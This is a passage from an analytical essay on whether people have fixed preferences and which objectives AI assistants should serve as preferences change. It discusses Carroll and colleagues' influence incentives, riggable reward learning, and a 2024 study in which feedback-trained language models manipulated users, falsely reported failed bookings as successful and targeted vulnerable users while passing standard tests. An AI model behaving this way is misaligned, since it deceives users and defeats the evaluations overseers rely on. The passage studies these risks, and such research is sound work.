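| 3 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Eventually | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |

Clara's listening rises by two-thirds, but the formula for *u* never changes. An assistant could treat *S* as part of the state of the world and keep θ constant, so the stability and independence assumptions would both hold. It could also give better advice by suggesting that Clara listen slightly more than she yet enjoys, since a fourth weekly hour in the first year would lower that year's value by 0.5 but raise the next year's by at least 0.72. Ines was doing something similar with her wine.

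Stigler and Becker explain attachment to tradition in a similar way. When a country modernises, the young usually change their habits more than the old. The old may have the same tastes as the young, but their skills suit the earlier way of life and they have few years left to benefit from learning new ones. Nadia's contentment at twenty-eight might have a similar explanation, since she has ten years' practice at running a household and none at university work. If one function covers both of her possible lives, the 9 and the 7 are on the same scale and can be compared directly.

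They also deny that advertising changes tastes. In their model, it changes a buyer's belief, right or wrong, about how much she will get from a product. They therefore treat her like La Fontaine's fox, who is wrong about the grapes, rather than Holton's, who has stopped wanting them.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

Addiction is a harder case, because addicts often seem to be at war with themselves. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, nevertheless explain it with stable preferences. A person's utility at each moment depends on her consumption *c* of the addictive good, her consumption *y* of everything else, and a stock *S* left by past use. In the simplest version the stock changes at the rate

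d*S*/d*t* = *c* − δ*S*,

where δ is the speed at which the effects of past use fade. A good is potentially addictive for someone if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. When utility is quadratic, this happens if

(σ + 2δ)*a* > *b*.

Here σ is her impatience, *a* is how much the stock increases the appeal of another dose, and *b* is how quickly further additions to the stock become more damaging. Suppose *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. The left side is then 0.125 for a patient person with σ = 0.05, so the good is not addictive for her, but it is 0.25 for an impatient person with σ = 0.3, so the good is addictive.

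The model also accounts for people who quit "cold turkey", because in a strong addiction present and future use each make the other so much more valuable that moderate use is worse than either heavy use or none. It also implies that smokers respond to future prices. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that earlier evidence for this was fragile, but finds that cigarette consumption fell after US states enacted tax increases and before the increases took effect. Some smokers therefore look ahead, though people who expected their tastes to change could also look ahead.

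A fixed function can fit behaviour without showing whether the behaviour is good for the person. Suppose we subtract 1.2*S* from Clara's formula. Her skill is already fixed when she chooses her hours for the year, so she makes the same choices. But the value of a year's listening now falls from 4.5 to 0.5 as the habit grows. An assistant that recorded only her hours could not tell whether music was enriching her life or harming it as a drug might. If Clara planned ahead, she would listen less under the second formula than under the first, and the assistant could learn from her plan how she valued her future when she made it. She might later disagree with that valuation.

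Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but cannot to single people who say they want to marry but cannot. They think both groups mean that they will act once the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term losses. They also say their theory does not imply that addicts are happy. In their account, people often become addicted because a divorce or a death has made them miserable, and they would be even more miserable without the drug.

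Becker and Murphy contrast their model with others in which two personalities compete for control, and one may enrol in a course to restrain the other. A smoker who joins a clinic, relapses and tries again can fit either description. An assistant that hides her cigarettes obstructs her plan if she is following a consistent one, but takes a side if two personalities are competing. According to *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Becker and Murphy's model implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to others. This follows only under the authority assumption that the smoker's own plan determines what is good for her.

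Stigler and Becker say that their hypothesis cannot be proved directly and that economists should judge it by its usefulness. That standard is fair for predicting cigarette sales but less helpful for Dana, whose change we could always attribute to a growing stock of "parenting capital". We could even say that humans and vampires share a constant taste for fulfilment, but an assistant would learn very little from this about how to help either.

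### Preferences as part of the history

A utility function can also cover whole histories that include what the person wanted at each moment. It could rank a life in which Ines freely gives up the orchestra above one in which her robot wears down her interest, even if she ends up content in both. The basic assistance game, with its constant θ, cannot express this difference.

Carroll and colleagues use a formal model in which a machine's actions can alter the person's state of mind. They prove that a larger fixed utility function is always available. Let *U* be any rule that scores complete histories of events, actions and states of mind. We can build a new model in which the "state" at each moment is the entire record so far. The new reward function is fixed. It gives zero at every step until the last, when it equals *U* for the completed history. A policy is best in the new model exactly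 when it is best according to *U*. So once someone has chosen *U*, we can restate any problem with changing preferences as one with a fixed reward function.

A function over histories is so general that it can fit past choices without guiding the next one. Ines's twenty coffees followed by five teas are one of 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sequences of drinks, and such a function can give the highest score to exactly that sequence. It would fit the record perfectly, but the robot would have no basis for choosing what to brew on the twenty-sixth morning, because another function that fits equally well ranks the other drink higher. Clara's formula is useful because its few numbers apply to every year.

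Carroll and colleagues also consider the simpler proposal of adding the person's mental state to the state of the world and using one reward function that depends on both. The natural way to do this is to score each step by the preferences she has at the time. But that already involves choosing which of her preferences count, and this choice rewards Ines's robot for spending the spring changing her mind. If the designer rejects this scoring method, the proposal does not specify how the reward should depend on her mental state. People also have views about situations in which their views would be different. In January, for example, Ines can object to a June in which the robot has made her happy to leave the orchestra.

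Two of their examples use the same numbers but prompt opposite intuitions. An AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories, and an AI trainer can nudge Diana into exercising. Bob and Diana each value the intervention at −100 beforehand and at 100 once it has changed them. Many people would side with Bob's earlier self and Diana's later self, but no rule based only on these numbers can support both judgments. A function over histories could treat exercise and conspiracy theories differently, but someone would still have to decide that it should, and Diana might reasonably prefer to be left alone.

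The designer could instead ask each person to rank the histories themselves. At twenty-five, Parfit's Russian would rank a life in which the peasants get his land, despite his later protests, above one in which he keeps it. At fifty he would reverse the ranking. Both rankings take account of his whole life, including his change of ideals, so his wife would still have to choose between them, even with the larger function.

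### Preferences about preferences

Perhaps a person's higher-order preferences, such as a smoker's wish to be free of her craving, can settle such disputes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a model built on these preferences in 1971. Gerald Dworkin later defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on ordinary, first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. If higher-order preferences stay fixed while first-order desires change, an assistant could serve the higher-order preferences. It would then interpret the smoker's complaint as a conflict within her, which Becker and Murphy overlook in their comparison with single people.

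Friedman raises a strong objection with the example of a wife brought up to obey, who dislikes washing the dishes but wishes she didn't. On Dworkin's account, she should use that wish to correct her dislike. As Colburn explains, Friedman thinks she may be more autonomous if she acts on her dislike and revises her ideal of obedience. An assistant that treated the ideal as fixed would help her suppress the dislike, which may be the only part of her outlook that her upbringing didn't shape.

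Moving up another level does not help, because she may also approve of her wish to be obedient, and the same upbringing could explain that approval. An assistant that looks for conflict between a person's desires and her higher-order preferences might also find none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes Thomas Hill's description of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites his guests and willingly moves to a new city for his career. She treats her own friendships as insignificant by comparison.

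A defender could count only higher-order preferences that are free of covert influence in Colburn's sense. That is reasonable, but the wife's dislike of the dishes may pass this test even if her ideal of obedience fails it. The assistant would then rely on how a preference arose, whatever its level. Higher-order preferences can also change. The young Russian wants to keep his socialist desires but may be glad to have lost them when he is older.

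### What a fully informed person would want

Another possible fixed standard is what the person would want if she knew enough. People who think a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her usually admit that her actual desires can mislead her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

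Peter Railton's version uses an ideal adviser, who is the person's own fully informed self. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains that, on this view, something is good for a person if this adviser, considering her actual situation, would want her to want it. This wording matters because the adviser may not want the same things for herself. A fully informed Kavita would not need a test of her well water, because she would already know the result, but she might want the actual Kavita to want one.

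*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a related goal for advanced AI, which is to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky had humanity's collective wishes in mind, but the same idea can apply to one person. It changes more than what the person knows. The wife in Friedman's example wishes to be perfectly obedient, so extrapolating her towards the person she wishes to be could make her problem worse.

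Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that such accounts are unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument. Suppose an ideal adviser has to tell Dana whether parenthood or a childless life would be better for her. An adviser who has lived neither life may lack information that only experience provides. If the adviser lives one after the other, her memories of the first will affect how she experiences the second. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will produce separate verdicts that may disagree, and someone must then combine them.

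The order in which the adviser lives the two lives could reverse her recommendation. Suppose she would value parenthood at 12 if she lived it first, and a childless life at 10 if she lived that first. If she is a parent first, she misses her child afterwards and values the childless life at 4. If she is childless first, she misses her freedom afterwards and values parenthood at 9. She therefore recommends parenthood after the first sequence and a childless life after the second, although she has lived both lives each time. David Velleman raised a related difficulty, that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she pictures them.

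Connie Rosati doubts that one adviser could appreciate very different lives. Norlin (1995), in a review of her work, contrasts choosing between licorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Choosing an ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but each of these lives requires sensibilities that the other would stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no stable personality on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that a person may not care about what moves her adviser, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to.

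Norlin replies that Rosati shows how puzzling such an adviser would be but does not prove that she is impossible. Rosati's objections also apply only to accounts that require *full* information. A designer could instead ask what Dana would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati also complains that these accounts identify a person with her current motives and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers this complaint in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by treating a person's ideals as part of her motives.

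Gwern thinks that Sobel's argument depends on requiring an adviser who never makes a mistake, a standard no moral theory could meet in every imaginable case. Stephen Campbell, a critic Gwern discusses, suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting rough results, as people do when they rank flavours of ice cream. Another critic, Anton Tupa, thinks that an adviser could know what matters about a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. These replies are enough to defend much ordinary advice against Sobel's argument. For example, someone can tell the woman with the unsuitable sweetheart what she needs to know about him without having lived her marriage.

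These theories do not guarantee a single utility function, however. Even if the present Dana and the mother she could become each had all the information she could absorb, they might still disagree, because they started with different values and can respond differently to the same facts. Fuller information might bring them to agree, but nobody can yet test that prediction. Carroll and colleagues add that the ideal states of mind these theories describe seem unreachable, so an assistant would always have to work with reports from people who fall short of them.

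Shemmer argues that a person's informed self could reasonably want her to want only what that self could reliably give her reason to want, which brings the ideal closer to real life. This works in Kavita's case because someone can explain the water test to her. It helps less with parenthood if Paul is right that nobody can convey to Dana what it will be like.

We also need a reason to rank a person's informed desires above her actual ones. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealisation to checking the battery in a watch. We check the battery because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Dana's wants make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them first. In simple cases there is a reason. Kavita, for example, already wants to avoid illness, and better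 information helps her do it. But when the "correction" consists of living through experiences that would replace Dana's values, it may serve no desire she has now.

### Description and authority

The claim that people have no fixed utility function can mean that no single function describes their choices. That is false if the function may contain anything, because a function over histories can fit any choices. The more interesting, empirical claim is that no reasonably simple function predicts what people will choose as their lives change. This may be wrong about music, many customs and some of what smokers do. It is more plausible for the Russian's loss of his ideals, where adding a "stock of conservatism" to the function would only rename the change.

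The statement can also mean that no function has the authority to determine what benefits a person merely because it fits her choices. A perfect fit would not change this claim. Suppose a short formula predicted everything Dana would choose and say, both as a mother and if she stayed childless. It would correctly predict two conflicting judgements of parenthood, and her assistant would still have to decide which to follow. Most of what transformative experience adds to the ordinary difficulty of prediction is a problem about authority. Nearly all of the challenge from adaptive preferences is too, since one simple function might describe Jayamma's choices throughout her working life.

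The distinction also affects the off-switch theorem. A designer can write a fixed function over histories that penalizes the robot's influence on Ines and ranks outcomes by her January preferences. But in June, Ines will decide by what she wants then, so her decision and the function's score can diverge, just as U₀ and U₁ did.

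## Machine objectives that allow preferences to change

Instead of looking for one function that covers both January and June, a designer can give Ines a separate reward function for each and then decide which of them her robot should serve. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model for this purpose, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a machine that acts step by step, changes the state of the world and collects rewards from a single reward function. The dynamic version has these parts:

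- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the mental states the person could be in, where a mental state θ includes everything that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences;
- *A*, the actions open to the machine;
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability of the next state of the world and the next mental state, given the present ones and the machine's action;
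- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ), a reward function for each mental state.

Each reward function can score any step, including those when the person is in a different mental state, so the model represents Ines's January view of June separately from the view she will have in June.

A policy specifies what the machine does in every situation. It is best by the standards of a mental state θ if it has the highest expected total reward when θ's reward function scores every step. A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every mental state the person could reach. The designer then has to choose an objective, a rule for scoring whole courses of events, and the model does not determine which one.

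Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes how likely she is to go through any given sequence of mental states, compared with a machine that always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences her. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect of the most rewarding plan.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

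The example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, has the following rewards at each step:

| Bob's mental state | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories makes him a believer at the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary state. The case is normatively ambiguous because the system should never show him the theories by ordinary Bob's standards, even if he has become a believer, but should always show them by the believer's standards.

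Suppose the designer scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment. Leaving him alone for *n* steps scores 10*n*. Showing him the theories throughout scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the others, for a total of 100(*n* − 2). Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three steps (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100).

Ordinary Bob could try to protect himself by objecting more strongly, but even if he valued the first exposure at −1,000, converting him would still produce more total value over 13 or more steps. He would have to exaggerate further whenever the system planned further ahead, and if the believer could exaggerate in reply, both would have to keep doing so indefinitely.

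Carroll and colleagues prove that long planning horizons create the same incentive in a whole class of cases. The person has two possible reward functions, the machine can move her from the first to the second but not back, and nothing happens by chance. Let r̄₁(π) be the long-run average reward per step from following policy π once she has changed, and let r̄₀(π′) be the average from a policy π′ that never changes her. In both averages, her preferences at each step score that step. If some policy π satisfies

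r̄₁(π) − max r̄₀(π′) > ε

for some positive ε, then every best policy changes her, provided the horizon is long enough. The reason is that the change takes a fixed number of steps to bring about, so its cost is fixed, while the advantage grows by about ε or more with every further step. Bob falls just outside the theorem because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but his numbers work in the same way. Converting him costs 110 once, since the first step yields −100 instead of 10, and gains 90 at each later step.

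The theorem concerns the best policy and does not show that a real system would find it. It also compares rewards across two mental states, so, like Pettigrew's weighted sum, it requires a common scale.

### Derek the poet

Scoring every step by the person's initial preferences can fail to remove the incentive, even though her later approval of a change then adds nothing to the machine's score. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and would value each step of it at −10.

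Derek's initial preferences imply that the assistant should get him writing and never let him stop. His total after a hundred steps would be −1,000 if each step were scored by the preferences he had at the time. The assistant does not aim to change what he wants, but it does so anyway, because living the life he first wanted makes him stop wanting it.

The same objective can also cause preference lock-in. If the designer first measures Bob's preferences when he already believes conspiracy theories, the system will keep showing them to him. If he recovers, it will convert him again. Measuring his preferences more often may not help, since a believer will ask to remain one each time.

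### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, who starts in his ordinary state, and for Derek.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | those the person has at that step | convert him | leave him alone |
| Final | those she has at the end | convert him | push him into poetry until the last step |
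| Initial | those she had at the start | leave him alone | push him into poetry |
| Natural-shifts | those she would have had at that step without the machine | leave him alone | push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | those she has at that step, but the machine may not alter their course | leave him alone | leave him alone |
| Myopic | those she has at that step, with no planning beyond it | leave him alone | push him into poetry |
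| Privileged | one set that the designer selects | depends on the set | depends on the set |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | all of them, each with a veto | leave him alone | leave him alone |

The real-time objective can override preferences that never change, even though the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Suppose someone's first reward function gives 5 when the machine leaves her alone and 0 when it intervenes, while her second gives 25 and 20. Intervening moves her to the second state, and leaving her alone returns her to the first. In both states she would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving her alone gives a total reward of 50, but intervening nine times and then stopping gives 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The machine therefore intervenes against her wishes, because she gives higher numbers to both options in the second state. Recommender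 systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Maximising final preferences appeals to people who trust hindsight, but it gives no weight to earlier objections, so converting Bob counts as worthwhile even if the system runs for a single step. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. If the assistant maximises her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than changing her diet. They see a similar risk in the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where people compare responses after reading them. A model can win such comparisons by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

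The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by judging outcomes by the preferences the person would have had without the assistant. It fails to do so in Derek's case, because without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. It also excludes any improvement that the person would not have reached alone. The constrained real-time objective permits only policies that leave the course of the person's preferences exactly as it would have been. That rules out influence by definition, but it would also rule out a tutor who gives a pupil a love of algebra. In most of the examples, the only policy it permits is to do nothing.

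Myopia should help because a machine that never looks ahead won't try to change people for the sake of later reward, though it can still influence them for immediate reward. Clickbait, for instance, gets more attention than news at first and then leaves readers disillusioned. A longer horizon can correct this because the machine counts the readers' lost trust, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. But a longer horizon also makes it worthwhile for the machine to convert Bob.

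It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by the expected length of the whole viewing session. If engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its choices, and its estimates are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy a long-term planner would choose.

With a privileged objective, the system serves one set of preferences that the designer considers correct, such as those of a fully informed person. This is enough if the designer chooses the right set, but choosing it is the whole difficulty. If the designer chose Derek's ambition, for example, the system would still turn him into an unhappy poet.

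### Why unanimity often permits only inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective to allow influence when it is clearly welcome. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU is the expected total reward by the standards of θ. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that is Pareto-efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better by one θ's standards without being worse by another's. Since each θ compares only its own totals, the objective needs no common scale.

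It works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor would be happy with either, the cook would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but all three think staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. But with Bob, any exposure to conspiracy theories lowers the total by ordinary Bob's standards, so only inaction passes. Diana's rewards for exercise have the same structure, so her AI trainer is never allowed to nudge her to work out.

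Inaction always passes the test because it is the baseline, but any other policy fails if the person would reject it in even one possible mental state. This includes mental states that the person could reach under some policy but never actually will. To help a smoker quit, an assistant would need a policy that the smoker would accept even in the middle of a craving. A more capable machine could bring about more mental states, so it would face more possible vetoes.

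The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the user who has not yet become disillusioned would veto the switch to news, because clickbait is better by her standards.

These examples are tiny, and they assume the machine knows every reward function exactly. They prove that each objective can fail or rule out useful help, but they don't show how often this would happen. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem in theory.

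### Learning a reward without steering it

A machine that learns its objective while pursuing it can also influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function can expect a reward of 10, compared with only 1 for the doctor's.

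If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact. Learning is then *uninfluenceable*, meaning the right reward function depends only on the world and the learner finds it by ordinary Bayesian updating. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, and learning is *riggable*.

Formally, learning is unriggable if the expected reward function,

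Σ P(*h* | π) E[*R* | *h*],

is the same for every policy π, where the sum runs over all possible histories *h*. This condition is weaker than being uninfluenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected result is an equal mixture of the two reward functions, so learning is unriggable. Yet when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career.

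Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable learner may accept a loss by every standard it could end up with. If asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. By the banker's standard, asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9, and by the doctor's, 1 instead of 0. Unriggable learners never make this kind of sacrifice, but they can still behave perversely. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Its goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so learning is unriggable, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

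An agent trained in a small simulated grid could predict that both parents would say "doctor", and it avoided asking either of them. Until it asked, it scored itself by an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions, so it took the banker's money and gave itself a score of 4.9. By the doctor's reward function it had earned −0.1, while an agent with uninfluenceable learning earned 0.9. In an assistance game, uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask. Here the agent chose to stay uncertain because it could predict that the answer would make its goal harder.

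The proposed solution is to base the machine's objective on a fact it cannot change. For example, the machine could be told to maximise whatever reward someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched it on. It could still tamper with the real envelope, but doing so would give it no information about what the person would have written.

In Ines's case, learning is riggable if the robot's target is what she wants in June, because the robot can affect what she will want. Learning is uninfluenceable if the target is what she wanted in January, or what she would have wanted in June without the robot. But this condition only prevents the robot from influencing what it learns, and the person can still change. An assistant that serves Derek's initial ambition has an uninfluenceable target and still makes him miserable. The envelope is close to the natural-shifts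 objective, and Derek's case is a counterexample to that objective as well.

The condition also makes it hard to let people correct the machine later. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to rule out steering must therefore settle a great deal in advance.

### What training on users' ratings has produced

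The models so far describe ideal optimisers, and real training might not find the strategies they predict. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users in 28 kinds of situation with about 128,000 different openings. In each cycle, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers retrained the model on those ratings.

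Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged drug use, violence or theft when the user would reward it for doing so. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with political views, however extreme. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks. In this simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. This case is the closest parallel to Ines's robot, which benefits from what she will approve of later, although Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic.

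Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and give it to them, while behaving properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

Countermeasures worked poorly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up to 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and unexpectedly began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training also increased harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

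Williams and colleagues tried planning horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the theorem about long horizons. More importantly, the users were programs with instructions about how to react. The study therefore shows that training finds and exploits weaknesses in feedback when they exist, but not how common those weaknesses are in people or that any model changed someone's lasting preferences.

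*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that misalignment also emerges when language models compete for simulated audiences. It warns that optimised output could increasingly shape people's preferences, but notes that real audiences might restrain the models because they have other sources of information and can punish fabrication.

Experiments show that AI systems can influence real people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. It also cites Costello and colleagues (2024), who used short conversations with an AI system to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, so a system can also move someone like Bob in the opposite direction. That effect lasted at least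 two months. These experiments measured opinions and beliefs, which may change more easily than core preferences. Together with the simulations, they make it plausible that a system could learn to influence real users, though neither kind of study observed this directly.

Personalisation would bring the two closer. A paid annotator is usually anonymous to the model, whereas a user's history can reveal what she will reward. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that learn each person's preferences, but concedes that such systems might gradually shift those preferences in commercially or politically useful directions. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system would appear to serve wishes it had helped create.

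### Keeping up with changing values

Several proposals from 2026 aim to stop AI systems from holding people to outdated values. Tomašev and colleagues use a mathematical model of people and their personal assistants. Each user has values *V*, and her assistant has a picture *M* of them. Circumstances favour certain values *E*, which drift over time. The user learns from her circumstances at rate *w*, the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength α, and the picture catches up with her at rate λ:

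d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*).

If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, the user eventually trails behind it by

(α + λ)*v* / (λ*w*).

With their default settings of α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, and a drift of 0.002 per step, the user trails by 0.08. Without the assistant's pull, she would trail by 0.04. If the assistant updated its picture of her values five times as fast, she would trail by 0.048. They prove that under steady drift, a stronger pull always increases the combined error of user and assistant. The user may not notice that both are falling behind, because the assistant still seems to understand her well: the gap between her values and its picture of them is *v*/λ, or 0.02, however strong the pull is.

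This is a clear account of how lock-in could happen unintentionally. But it treats *E* as the best set of values for the circumstances, which makes *E* a version of the privileged objective. If society were drifting towards Bob's conspiracy theories, his resistance would count as maladaptation under the model. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. The assistant in the model can also pull people only towards their past, so the model leaves out assistants that lead people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

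*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a way to update a system without retraining it from scratch. The method learns a small set of basic reward functions from many people's choices and represents each person by the weights she puts on those functions. A "jury" of these personal models then votes on the AI's possible answers. As values change, developers collect a few comparisons from new people, work out their weights and add the resulting models to the jury, while the basic functions stay the same.

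Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose moral outlooks she specified by hand. With 20 comparisons per person, the estimated models ranked pairs of answers correctly 91, 86 and 90 per cent of the time respectively. This shows that the method can recover new weights from a small number of comparisons when the basic functions already capture what people care about. A value that nobody had considered when developers chose those functions would be harder to represent.

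To keep the jury current, Freedman suggests retaining only members from the last ω periods. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, the part of the jury's error that comes from outdated members is at most

(ω − 1)δ/2.

With δ = 0.02, this is 0.04 for a window of five periods and 0.1 for a window of eleven. A longer window makes the jury less up to date but gives it more members, and so a better sample. The full bound adds the errors from sampling people and from estimating their weights.

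The window also determines whose values count. If we used the method for one person, with a juror for each year of her life, a five-year window would give equal votes to her five most recent selves and none to the rest. The result would then depend heavily on the voting rule, as it did for Freedman's mixed jury, drawn equally from the three centuries. On a question about gender equality, two of the four rules most often chose the answer preferred by the sixteenth-century jury, and the other two most often chose the one preferred by the twentieth-century jury. Parfit's Russian and his wife would face the same problem if the young socialist and the older conservative each had a vote.

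By design, the method also treats changes in values the same way whatever caused them. Suppose an assistant converts most of a population to a conspiracy theory, as the system in the example does to Bob. New jurors would accurately report what people now want, and as they replaced the old jurors, the jury's tracking error would fall.

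## Telling acceptable preference change from unacceptable

Freedman's jury does not consider how people came by their new preferences. But a ban on all influence would be too strict, since teachers, therapists and friends often change what people want for the better. Designers need a test that separates acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

Three cases help to compare the tests that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed. Clara has taken up listening to string quartets and starts lessons with a music teacher. He assigns modern pieces that she finds ugly and explains what to listen for, and after a year she loves them. Omar used to spend his evenings watching videos about history, cooking and football. His video service recommends whatever will keep him watching longest, and over six months it offers him less and less history and cooking, until he no longer misses them.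 Dana's assistant predicts that she would be happy as a parent. It tells her true stories about contented parents and suggests visits to friends with babies until she decides to have a child, and she is later glad she did.

### Who controls the change

*The Value Change Problem* (Ammann, 2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how a change came about, so a legitimate change can still be for the worse, just as a government that took office legitimately can pass bad laws. Judging the process avoids having to choose whether to evaluate the change by the person's old standards or her new ones.

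Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel gets bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, whereas Elsa could not, even if she went to the first meetings freely.

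Clara's lessons pass this test easily, because she chose them, knows what her teacher is doing and can leave. Her reasons for starting were proleptic in Callard's sense. A seven-year-old whose parents signed her up is a harder case, because children can't direct their own education in this way, yet much of it is plainly acceptable. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and names parenting and education as areas for testing it.

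Omar resembles another of Ammann's characters, Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps showing videos about it. Ammann finds Finley's change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Omar could close the app whenever he liked, but he never set out to change, the company behind the app puts its own revenue first, and the app's pull may make it harder for him to reflect and stop.

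The service may also prevent changes that Omar would have welcomed. He can't discover a love of opera if opera never appears on his screen. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse, in which people adopt a simple measure of what they care about and then stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. Students who concentrate on grades, for example, may neglect curiosity, which grades measure poorly. An assistant could prevent welcome changes while satisfying stable preferences, so this harm would not show up in a fixed-utility model.

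Dana can tell her assistant to stop at any time before she conceives. Once her child is born she cannot turn back, and that is when her preferences change most. If a preference change were acceptable only when the person could stop at any point, parenthood would be suspect even for someone who had thought it over alone for years. Some worthwhile changes are also more dangerous to stop midway than to finish. It seems better to require that a person be able to stop until she commits, and to count it against the assistant if it hurried Dana into committing. The verdict then depends on whether she knew the assistant was trying to persuade her and had a fair chance to hear the other side.

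### Permission to be changed

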